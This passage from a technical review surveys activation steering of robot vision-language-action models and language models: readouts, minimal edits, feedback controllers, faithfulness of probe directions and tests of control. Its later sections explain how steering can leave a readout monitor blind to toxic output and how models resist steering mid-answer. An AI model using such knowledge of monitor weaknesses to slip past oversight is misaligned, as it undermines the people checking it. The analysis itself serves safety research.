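Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted readouts to π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO (simulated household tasks) and DROID (real robot arms), and to OpenVLA on BridgeData V2 (also real robots). For each quantity, they report the best layer's score on a held-out tenth of the data. They chose the layer using that same tenth, which slightly inflates the scores.

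The hand's position was easy to read (see the first section). Readouts of its orientation had R² values from 0.53 to 0.99, and readouts of whether the gripper was open or closed were almost perfect. High scores are less surprising for models that receive the robot's own measurements, because the answer is partly in the input. OpenVLA gets only a single image, so its readouts had to recover the position from that.

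Scores for the commanded movement were clearly lower, and they fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while those for position and orientation hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's scripted demonstrations taught the models a fairly rigid link from state to movement. Human operators are less consistent, and if two people reach for the same cup differently, no readout can predict both movements from the same scene.

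The same paper's 2026 conference abstract contrasted the models more sharply, describing OpenVLA's movement features as poorly separable and those of π0.5 as accurately recoverable. The latest version drops this contrast and reports that the gap between simulated and real data is larger than any gap between model designs. The newer reading seems safer, because OpenVLA was tested only on real-world data, so the effect of its design can't be separated from the effect of the data.

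Buurmeijer and colleagues tested whether edits along a readout's weights w affect the output by adding αw at one layer at a time in π0 and π0-FAST and varying α. Averaged over 50 simulated episodes, each of the six continuous commands changed gradually with α, generally in the right order. The gripper command responded less regularly. Edits at later layers had less effect, perhaps because activations there are larger and an edit of fixed size matters less.

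### Limits on how high the arm lifts

The main tests used π0.5 with frozen weights and applied the minimal edit each time the model ran. In the first test, the robot had to carry objects in ten LIBERO tasks while keeping its lift either below 0.10 m or above 0.20 m. Each method had 100 attempts. Buurmeijer and colleagues counted an attempt as compliant only if the lift satisfied the bound during the carrying phase, and they scored task success separately.

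The minimal edit substantially raised compliance under both bounds, and the robot still completed most tasks. Adding the constraint to the written instruction had almost no effect. This fits what Grant and colleagues found in three other tests of robot policies, including π0.5. The policies succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the correct one, and the camera images largely determined the movement.

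Another comparison method was value-vector steering, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced for robots. Part of each layer adds up fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activity. The method finds neurons whose vectors favor a word such as "up" and sets their activity to a constant. This fixed edit reached about 74% compliance with the upper bound and 0% with the lower one.

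Rejection sampling draws several candidate chunks from the model without editing its activations, then executes one that satisfies the bound, or the one that violates it least if none does. Compliance stayed below 10% for both bounds even with 100 candidates. Extra candidates help only if the model sometimes proposes a compliant movement, and here it apparently almost never did. Median computing time rose by 16% with 5 candidates and by 583% with 100, compared with about 1% for the minimal edit.

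However, a much simpler method, action clipping, also did well. It changes the commanded movement itself whenever that movement would break the bound. It needed no tuning for the upper bound, but it needed a 4 cm margin for the lower bound because the arm can rise only a little in one control step and has to start early.

Clipping applies the same safety filter from control engineering to the robot's commands instead of its activations. The commands determine lift almost directly, so there is no need to estimate it from activations and rely on the movement matching the estimate. If a designer can write the constraint as a formula in terms of the commands, clipping is the better choice because it acts on the movement itself. Editing activations is useful when no such formula is available.

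### Grasps and choices of object

Constraints on which part of a mug to hold, or which of two objects to pick up, are of that second kind. A clipping rule would first have to locate the handle and then work out which movements lead to it. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with the desired outcome, from 100 simulated rollouts for the bottle and 50 on a real arm for each of the others.

| Desired outcome | Unedited | Prompting | Value vectors | Minimal edit |
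|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle held at its base, not its top | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug held by its handle, not its rim | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The mug result is the most convincing. The robot picked up the mug with every method, so the methods differed only in how it held the mug. For the bowls, the minimal edit led value vectors by 50 rollouts to 47, which could be chance. Value vectors also did much worse than no edit on the bottle, so their effect is hard to predict from one task to the next.

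A perfect score in 50 rollouts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. These two tests checked only whether the robot handled the right object, not whether it finished loading the blender or the oven. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety and could complement filters on the robot's commands.

They fitted the readouts to the 50 recorded rollouts of the unedited model, so the examples took no extra robot time. But those rollouts used the same setups as the tests, so it is unknown whether the mug readout would work in a different kitchen.

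### Adjusting the strength over time

The minimal edit changes at every run of the model because it is computed from the current activation. Babu and colleagues (June 2026) instead measure what the robot has done so far and adjust the strength of value-vector steering accordingly. Their method, CTRL-STEER, first looks for neurons related to the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". After a manual check, it keeps ten of these neurons and replaces their activity with a number α that changes at every time step.

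In the first version, a PID controller sets α. The error is the target minus the current height or speed, and α is 4 times the error, plus 0.5 times the sum of errors so far, plus the latest change in the error. All ten neurons get the same α, which must stay between 0 and 20. The target height is twice the hand's starting height, and the target speed is 30 cm/s. The unedited robot never reached either target.

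In the second version, a small learned controller sets a separate α for each neuron. Its inputs are the ten activities, their latest changes, the previous settings and the elapsed time. Babu and colleagues train it by trial and error, separately for each task, starting from the PID controller's behavior. The reward combines the height or speed with a bonus for finishing the task.

They tested both on OpenVLA in four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table averages their figures over the four groups.

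| Method | Mean height (m) | Tasks completed | Mean speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.792 | 71.4% | 14.24 | 71.4% |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 0.791 | 70.8% | 14.40 | 71.6% |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 0.756 | 27.4% | 12.31 | 1.9% |
| PID | 0.791 | 71.0% | 14.26 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.787 | 73.9% | 14.21 | 76.1% |

The closed-loop versions avoided the collapse in success rates that strong fixed steering caused, which Babu and colleagues present as evidence of a better trade-off between steering and completing tasks. But the closed-loop versions hardly steered. The PID version lowered the mean hand height by 1 mm and raised the mean speed by 0.02 cm/s, although its targets were about twice the starting height and twice the average speed. Both changes are far smaller than the spread between tasks.

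Mean speed is a crude measure because the robot spends much of its time standing still while it grasps, so Babu and colleagues also report how far the speed exceeds 20 cm/s while the robot is moving fast. This excess averaged 3.01 cm/s over the four groups without steering, 3.00 with PID and 2.95 with the learned controller. The 95th percentile of height changed by at most 6 mm in every group but one, where the learned controller lowered it by 26 mm.

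The published gains may explain why the speed didn't change. Suppose the controller measures speed in meters per second, and the robot moves at 0.14 when the target is 0.30. The error of 0.16 contributes 0.64 to α, and twenty such errors, the length of the controller's horizon, contribute another 1.6. The total of about 2.2 is less than half the weakest fixed setting, which also had almost no effect. If the controller measured speed in centimeters per second, α would reach its limit of 20 at once, and a fixed strength of 20 ruined nearly every task. For height, the neurons' effects may also partly cancel, because the neurons came from a list containing both "up" and "down" and the PID controller gives them all the same α.

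One of the height measures is also misleading because it adds up the height above a threshold over the whole rollout, so it grows when a robot fails and keeps hovering until time runs out. On another model, X-VLA, strong fixed steering raised this measure from 162 to 627, while the mean height fell by 2 cm and success dropped from 59% to 25%.

The learned controller's training on each task included a bonus for finishing, so its higher success rate may come from making the model a little more reliable and have little to do with steering. When Babu and colleagues trained it for speed without the PID starting point, average success fell back to 71%.

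The method had a larger effect on pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, also run in simulation. Average speed rose from 16.9 cm/s to 18.9 with PID and 21.4 with the learned controller, and success rose from 40% to 46% and 49%, respectively. Strong fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s but completed only 15% of the tasks. The two controllers gave a better trade-off between speed and success, although the robot was still well short of its 30 cm/s target.

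CTRL-STEER added 8% to the model's ordinary run time per step with PID and 12% with the learned controller.

### World action models

World action models also output robot movements, but they predict what the scene will look like too, usually with a network built from a video generator. They often fail after small changes, such as a different camera angle. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (July 2026) tried to restore the activations these models have under normal conditions. Their method, WA-LQR, adapts the planned feedback of Activation-LQR to much larger networks.

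Size is the main obstacle, because the method needs each layer's Jacobian. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) estimates that one Jacobian for a video generator would take more than 30 petabytes, which implies about 90 million numbers per activation state. WA-LQR therefore describes each activation with only 64 coordinates, which reduces each layer's matrix to 64 × 64 entries. To choose the coordinates, Hong and colleagues run the model on pairs of inputs, such as a clean image and a noisy one, and find the 64 directions that capture most of the differences between the two sets of activations.

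In these coordinates, the controller works like Activation-LQR, with its readout along the average difference between normal and disturbed activations. It plans across the layers of a single refinement pass, not across passes or later images. The penalty on edits grows with each new chunk of movements until steering nearly stops. The plan doesn't account for anything outside the 64 coordinates.

Hong and colleagues tested three models on household tasks from LIBERO with a rotated camera, a different starting position for the gripper, or noise in the images. They compared WA-LQR with a fixed steering vector. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

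| Model and disturbance | Unedited | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

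Both methods helped a great deal against image noise on the first two models. On LingBot-VA, the fixed vector clearly reduced success under noise, from 59% to 38%, which Hong and colleagues attribute to oversteering. With WA-LQR, success was 56%. The other differences are less certain because each figure has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points. For example, WA-LQR's 10-point lead over the fixed vector on Cosmos-Policy's camera test is less than two standard errors of the difference.

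The failure on LingBot-VA was predictable. Before steering anything, Hong and colleagues had projected the activations onto the three main directions of difference and tried to separate normal from disturbed inputs with a flat boundary. This worked well on Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT and poorly on LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, steering helped more when the separation was better. This check is much easier to run than a set of rollouts, so it is a useful first step for any readout-based controller.

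The clearest argument for feedback is how sensitive the fixed vector was to its strength. On Cosmos-Policy with image noise, success was 51% at a strength of 0.05, 67% at 0.1, 33% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. The table shows the fixed vector at its best strength for that test, which a user with a new disturbance wouldn't know. Hong and colleagues tuned WA-LQR too, but they don't report how its success varies with strength, so it isn't clear how much less sensitive it is.

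Like Activation-LQR, WA-LQR aims at a setpoint and edits any activation that isn't exactly there. A target interval around normal activations would leave an undisturbed robot's activations unedited. All the reported success rates come from disturbed scenes, so it would be worth testing how WA-LQR affects an undisturbed robot.

### Reading the future and choosing a direction

The readouts so far assign a number to an activation without knowing what the robot will do next. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (September), argue that this is often the wrong quantity. Someone who wants to keep a cup upright needs to know where it will be after the next movement, and that depends on the movement. They therefore let the readout's weights depend on the planned actions:

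future value = λ(x) · γ(u)

Here λ(x) is the activation in state x, u is a candidate chunk of movements, and γ(u) is a list of weights computed from that chunk.

Their toy example is a vehicle with sideways position p and heading θ, driving at speed v and turning at rate ω. Its sideways position changes at the rate θv. After one second the position is

p + θ·S₁ + S₂₁

where S₁ is the distance driven and S₂₁ adds up the driving weighted by how much the vehicle has already turned. This is linear in (p, θ, 1), with weights (1, S₁, S₂₁) that depend only on the actions. With p = 0 and θ = 0.2, driving at speed 1 while turning at 0.5 gives S₁ = 1 and S₂₁ = 0.25, so the vehicle ends up at 0.45. The order of actions matters. A vehicle that drives first and turns on the spot afterwards has S₂₁ = 0, because it had not yet turned when it drove.

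Quantities like S₁ and S₂₁ form the signature of a path. Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems and under some regularity conditions, a finite activation can make any finite set of future quantities linear in this way, to any desired accuracy. The proof shows that such activations can exist, but a trained model may not have them.

A second theorem, on steering, assumes that the model's probability of choosing each chunk depends exponentially on the match between the activation and the chunk's signature. Moving the activation by α in the right direction then multiplies each chunk's probability by e^(α × future value), up to a common factor. The expected future value changes with α at a rate equal to the variance of that value over the chunks. Variance can't be negative, so increasing α never lowers the expected future value. In the vehicle example, the expected position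 rose from 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8. It leveled off at 0.688 because the model can only choose among the movements it has. The direction depends on the state, so it has to be recomputed as the robot moves.

Real VLAs don't choose their movements by this formula, so Jeong and colleagues tested the idea on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that computes a chunk of eight commands at once from its last layer's activations. The task was to put two mugs on two plates in LIBERO. They recorded 788 states and, in 404 of them, ran 32 different chunks in the simulator. An ordinary readout of the current state estimated the two mugs' current heights well (R² of 0.96 and 0.97) but their heights after the chunk much less well (0.64 and 0.62). Adding a term that depends on both state and actions raised the later scores to 0.95 and 0.96.

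They then edited the activation and measured how the next chunk changed, in 20 held-out states for each of seven quantities. Pushing along the ordinary readout's weights, the direction the minimal edit uses, lowered the hand by 4.2 mm when it was meant to raise it. The same kind of push moved three other quantities clearly the wrong way and had no effect on another.

Jeong and colleagues got far better results with a direction that accounts for how the model turns activations into commands. They computed how the predicted outcome changes with each entry of the activation, through the model's output stage. Steering along this gradient raised the hand by 9.8 mm, about as much as the best direction computed from the simulator (9.5 mm). The steering worked in the right direction throughout the tested range in 138 of 140 states.

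With the gradient recomputed at each new chunk, the steering changed the path and pace of the arm's approach to the mugs over 2.4 seconds. The hand ended 9 cm from the white mug when steered toward it, 11.8 cm without steering and 20 cm when steered away. Steering toward the yellow-and-white mug reduced the hand's distance from that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the robot still went for the white mug first.

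This shows that the readout's weights w can be a bad direction for an edit even when the readout is accurate. It doesn't contradict Buurmeijer and colleagues, who edited the vision-language part of a different model and found that behavior did follow the edits. A designer could keep the target interval and replace w in the minimal edit with the gradient g of the predicted outcome. The shortest edit that shifts the outcome by d would then be dg/‖g‖², which is exact if the output stage is linear and approximate otherwise.

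*RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) fits linear readouts to the activations of π0.5's action expert to predict whether a rollout will fail. In each layer, it adds a fixed vector at the action token where the readout is most accurate. The vector lies along the readout's weights, and its length is 3% to 20% of the activation's. On 15 LIBERO tasks with changed backgrounds or object positions, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a vector in a random direction gave 44.0%. On a real arm, success rose from 24% to 44% for removing a memory module and from 12% to 32% for unplugging a USB connector.

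Lei and colleagues pushed activations along the weights of a readout that predicts failure, and tried the opposite sign when the first made things worse. In 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and both real ones, they ended up pushing toward predicted failure, whereas a minimal edit with an upper bound on predicted failure would always push away from it. Three of the four largest improvements came from pushing toward predicted failure, including one from 19.3% to 72.7%.

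Lei and colleagues suggest that the direction encodes some factor that the task needs neither too little nor too much of. If so, a target interval with two bounds would suit the problem better than pushing the activations either way along the direction. Nobody has tried this yet, and choosing the bounds would take more than a classifier that separates success from failure. The factor may also differ between tasks that look alike. A vector fitted on one soup-can task lowered success on another from 59% to 46%, apparently because the robot confused the can with butter in the first task and with salad dressing in the second.

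## Does a readout in range mean behaviour in range?

In experiments so far, holding a readout in range usually moved behavior in the requested direction, but not to the requested value. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that readout and text would agree exactly under one condition. Real readouts fail to meet that condition in ways that explain much of the difference between requested and actual behavior.

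### The condition that would be enough

Let f(x) be the readout of an activation x at some layer, including any sigmoid. Let g(x) be the score that the model's text gets after the remaining layers have processed x. The lemma requires

f(x) = g(x) for every possible activation x

An activation then has a readout between L and U exactly when it leads to a text score between L and U. The edit moves x's readout into this interval, so the text's score is in range too.

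This condition is stronger than necessary. It would be enough if every activation that leaves the controller with its readout in range led to text in range. But even that depends on the later layers, which play no part in fitting the readout. The readout is trained to recognize toxicity in finished comments, while g depends on text the model has yet to write. The two agree only to the extent that models write text similar in toxicity to what they have read.

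The condition can't hold at the last layer of models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which rescale the final activation to a standard length before scoring the next token. As a result, x and 2x give the same predictions, even though w·x doubles. Also, g isn't really a function of one activation, because later layers use the activations of earlier tokens too, and the text depends on which tokens the model samples afterwards.

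### Readable but unused

A readout can be accurate even if the later layers ignore the direction it reads. In that case, moving the activations along that direction can bring the readout into range without changing the model's behaviour.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) measured how often this happens in two tasks where they knew what a correct edit should do. They call a readout intervention-faithful if editing along it changes the network's output as a correct edit should. Their measure, the intervention loss, is the average squared difference between the output after the edit and the correct output.

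The first task uses a small transformer that predicts the next symbol generated by a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a belief, the probability of each hidden state, which determines the correct probabilities for the next symbol. Emneby and colleagues ran the network on every sequence of up to eight symbols and fitted readouts of the belief. They then used the shortest edit that shifted these readouts by chosen amounts. This is the minimal edit for several readouts, with setpoints instead of intervals.

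For the second task, they gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts that named a person and continued "was born in 19". They fitted a readout of the birth year at layer 8, then replaced the component of one person's activation along the readout's direction with the same component of another person's activation. This is again a minimal edit that gives the first activation the second person's readout. The model's predicted decade should then move to that of the second person.

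They compared three ways of finding a direction. Ordinary least squares minimizes only the readout's squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖², and they chose the λ, among those they tried, with the lowest intervention loss. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction on the results of the swaps rather than on accuracy, so it serves as a reference for what an edit along one direction can achieve.

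| Task and method | Readout error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Symbols, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Symbols, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth year, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

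Least squares gave the most accurate readouts on both tasks, but edits along those readouts had almost no effect on behaviour. On birth years, the loss was 13.7 with or without the edit. With ridge regression, the typical miss on birth years fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7, and the loss on the symbol task fell by a factor of about 110.

Testing a readout on new examples, the usual safeguard, doesn't reliably reveal the problem. It revealed it on Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the fitting examples to 0.38 on others. On the symbol task, though, the least-squares readout was still more than ten times as accurate as the ridge readout on new sequences, and edits along it had no effect.

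### Why the weights land on quiet directions

The cause is a division by a small number. Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated over the dataset. Emneby and colleagues show that the fitted weight on each component is

c/(s² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, s² is its variance and n is the number of examples. Least squares has λ = 0. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance by chance, typically of size s/√n when the target has a standard deviation of 1. Its least-squares weight is then about 1/(s√n), which grows without limit as s shrinks.

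Suppose there are 8,000 examples and two components. The network uses the first, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9 with the target. The second is noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Least squares gives the first a weight of 0.45 and the second a weight of about 1.12. With the penalty that worked best on Llama, λ = 10,000, the weights fall to 0.34 and about 0.0001.

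The minimal edit makes the problem worse because it moves the activations in the direction of the readout's weights. To raise the least-squares readout by 1, it moves the useful coordinate by 0.31 and the noise coordinate by 0.77, which is 77 standard deviations of the noise coordinate. For the ridge readout, it moves the useful coordinate by 2.9 and leaves the noise coordinate almost unchanged. The least-squares edit is much shorter, with a length of 0.83, but only because the large weight on the noise coordinate lets a small movement change the readout.

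On the symbol task, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares readout's squared weight. Chance can't explain the covariance there, since the data include every sequence, and Emneby and colleagues don't identify its source. On Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

As the penalty strength λ increases, the readout error rises steadily, while the intervention loss falls and then rises again. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of edits, whereas RAPTOR chooses it by held-out accuracy. Cheng and Amo Alonso list no penalty, but their edits did change the text. This may be partly because stopping training before the weights grow large can act like a penalty.

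The theory explains why least squares fails but doesn't explain why ridge regression works. The evidence for ridge regression comes from one small network and one language model. It covers only readouts of continuous quantities, whereas most text controllers use classifiers. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ on the same data they used to report the losses.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem interpreting decoders of brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the second sensor as large a weight as the first, even though the second carries none of the signal. A surgeon who used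 the weights to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

A decoder's weights w are used to extract a signal from the recordings, whereas its pattern describes how the recordings change when the signal changes. For a linear decoder, the pattern is proportional to S·w, where S is the covariance matrix of the recordings.

The pattern also answers a question about edits. Suppose a move should cost little where activations vary a lot and a great deal where they hardly vary, nearly the reverse of COAST's weighting. The matching measure is θᵀS⁻¹θ, the squared length weighted by the inverse covariance. As with COAST's measure, the cheapest edit that shifts a readout by d under a cost θᵀΣθ is

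θ = d · Σ⁻¹w/(w·Σ⁻¹w)

With S⁻¹ in place of Σ, this becomes

θ = d · Sw/(w·Sw)

The smallest edit now points along the pattern instead of the weights. Sw contains the covariance of each activation entry with the readout, and w·Sw is the readout's variance. The edit therefore changes each entry by the amount a straight-line fit of that entry against the readout would predict for a readout difference of d.

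In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes have average recordings of (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and within each class the covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), while the pattern is (1, 0). The second entry has the same average in both classes, but it gets the larger weight because it helps cancel noise in the first.

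Two edits each move the readout of the first class's average from −1.5 to exactly 1.5, the second class's readout. The ordinary minimal edit adds (0.6, 1.2), which gives (−0.9, 1.2). It moves the first entry, the only one that differs between the classes, a fifth of the way to the second class's average, and it puts the second entry about three standard deviations from its usual value. The weighted edit adds (3, 0), which gives the second class's average.

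In language models, a readout's weights and its pattern point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 readouts that predict whether a model can recover from a failed answer. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while the pattern and the difference between class averages had a cosine of 0.99.

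Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested which direction changes behavior more. In three models, they compared a series of directions running from near the best classifier's weights to the difference between class averages. To compare them fairly, they scaled each edit to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. That change measures disturbance more directly than the edit's length does.

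In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was either the best direction for reading or one closer to the difference between averages. For truthfulness, steering with the best readout's weights changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found the same trend on a set of bird photographs, with results improving steadily as the direction moved from the weights toward the pattern.

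The difference between averages is a worse detector, however. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 60% to 89% of the time, against 96% to 98% for the best readout. A controller that both reads and edits along it would act on the wrong text more often. The designer doesn't have to use one direction for both. For any direction u with w·u ≠ 0, the edit

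θ = (c − r)u/(w·u)

moves the readout from r exactly to the bound c. The controller can read with accurate weights and push along the pattern, and the guarantee on the readout survives. The gradient that Jeong and colleagues used in a robot model is another possible u.

### Whether later layers undo the edit

Later layers can counteract an edit, even one along a direction that the network uses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers deleted part of a network and other parts compensated. In one, later layers made up for some of the loss, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. In another, part of the repair came from the rescaling of activations between layers. Deleting a component is a cruder change than a small edit, so these studies show only that such repair is possible.

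McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, saw models recover while an edit was still running. The researchers asked practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered the models toward an unrelated topic, such as body positions, at every generated token. In 3.8% of 4,877 trials, Llama-3.3-70B stopped, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and no model did so without steering.

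Much of this recovery depends on the text already in the context. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But seeing its own on-topic words explained only about half of the model's improvement after a correction. McKenzie and colleagues counted only corrections that the model announced, so the true rate may be higher. Their pushes were also strong and deliberately irrelevant, while a minimal edit is usually smaller and aims at something plausible in context. Even with minimal edits, though, the content of the text can stop matching the shift in the activations within a single answer.

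Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether later computation uses an edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the hidden activation of one written state, along differences between class averages, without changing the visible text. On two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A small edit at one layer can therefore change what the model computes next.

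Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish. Replacing the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt with correct examples had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. The usual steering vector had 54% of the effect of the multi-layer replacement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural difference between the two activations. At the natural length, it had almost no effect.

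An edit that stops at the edge of an interval will often be about as long as a natural difference, so at a single layer it may be too small to change behaviour. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and picked settings where large vectors worked well. Still, their result fits the experiments in which LiSeCo and activation capping needed edits at many layers.

### A controlled readout stops being evidence

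Once the controller edits the activations, a low toxicity readout is no longer evidence that a text is harmless, because the controller produces low readouts whatever the text is like.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts would be toxic, and a readout flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Without edits, 20 of the 740 unflagged texts are toxic, or 2.7%. Now suppose the controller edits the activations of every flagged text, and this prevents toxicity in half of the 180 toxic ones. All 1,000 readouts are then within the bound, but 110 of the texts, or 11%, are toxic. The readouts alone wouldn't reveal this, because they would all be within the bound whether the edits had prevented toxicity in all 180 texts or in none.

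A second readout fitted to the same layer and labels is a poor check because the edit moves it too. The cosine between refitted RAPTOR readouts was typically 0.90. At that cosine, if the weight vectors have equal length, an edit that lowers one readout by 10 lowers the other by 9.

The readout just before the edit is still useful. It shows how often the controller intervenes and how large its edits need to be, and a sudden rise in either may mean that users have started sending a different kind of prompt. But edits at earlier layers may already have affected this readout. Checking behavior requires measuring it directly, with human readers, a classifier that scores the text, or a simulator that tracks the arm.

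### Six tests of control

Studies that measure behavior must still choose what to measure. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) proposes six tests, all using quantities computed from a model's output, such as the score of the right answer to a multiple-choice question minus the average score of the wrong ones. Zhang edits the network in at most eight places, selected by three different methods.

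Zhang also compared two ways of computing the directions. The first takes the difference between activations on the tested prompt and on a partner prompt that already gives the target output. The second uses a fixed average of such differences over training examples. A controller in normal use can only use the second, because a new question has no partner prompt. The table gives the results for science and mathematics questions on Qwen3-4B.

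| Test | What it asks | Direction from the tested prompts | Fixed average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does the output come close to its target at the standard strength? | 16 of 16 runs | 0 of 16 |
| Signed reversal | Does the opposite edit bring back the original output? | 23 of 24 runs | 0 of 24 |
| Dose response | Does the output rise steadily with strength? | 15 of 24 runs | 12 of 24 |
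| Feedback | Can a controller hit several targets by adjusting the strength? | 133 of 144 targets | 22 of 144 |
| Preservation | Do predictions on unrelated prompts stay almost unchanged? | 0 of 24 runs | not tested |
| Reuse | How much of the target change carries over to new questions? | 99% | 2% |

The reachability row covers two of the three selection methods. For the 99% in the last row, Zhang also refitted the strengths on the new questions, while the 2% is for an intervention with everything frozen. The edit's locations in the network carried over to the new questions, but the complete edit, including its strengths, didn't.

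With the fixed direction, the output rose steadily with strength in half of the dose-response runs and fell steadily in the other half. A feedback controller designed on the assumption that more strength moves the output toward the target would push the wrong way in the runs where the effect is reversed. Measuring the output lets the controller correct for not knowing the right strength in advance, but not for a direction whose effect changes sign between runs.

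A method can pass one test of control and fail others. On a test of whether Qwen3-1.7B refuses requests, the output rose with each increase in strength in all 48 runs, but no run reached its target or reversed. The main evidence that text follows LiSeCo's intervals is also an orderly dose response, which is weak evidence of control by itself.

It is unsurprising that Zhang's edits failed the preservation limit, because the limit is strict and the edits had no penalty for side effects. They also used the same strength for every prompt, whereas the minimal edit's strength varies by prompt. Nobody has run all six tests on a target-interval controller. The experiments on LiSeCo cover dose response, some side effects and part of reuse, the last through tests on poems, speeches and code.

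### What a partial effect is worth

Defenders of these controllers can accept all of this and still find them useful. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's tests, higher intervals reliably gave more toxic, negative or English text. A designer can therefore try a series of intervals on typical prompts, score the text with a separate classifier, and keep the interval that gives an acceptable share of such text. The readout doesn't have to be a true probability for this to work, because the designer has measured the effect of each interval directly.

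The exact bound also helps with this calibration because a narrow interval, unlike a fixed steering vector, brings the readouts of different prompts to nearly the same value. The link from the readout to the text remains uncertain, but a designer can measure it once for each setting.

How far to trust the measurement depends on how rare failures have to be and who chooses the prompts. If a test finds no failures in n texts, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n. Cheng and Amo Alonso's toxicity test used at most 186 prompts per model, so even with no toxic outputs, the true rate could have been 1.6%. Showing that fewer than 1 text in 10,000 is toxic would take about 30,000 texts without a failure. That is practical for short texts scored by an automatic classifier, but not for trials on a robot arm. The result would also hold only for prompts like the tested ones, and an attacker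 would have good reason to use different ones.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also see the gap between readout and behaviour as useful, because how closely the text follows a controlled readout tests whether the network uses what the readout measures. In Emneby and colleagues' experiments, the intervention loss served as this test and identified the penalty that made an inert readout work.
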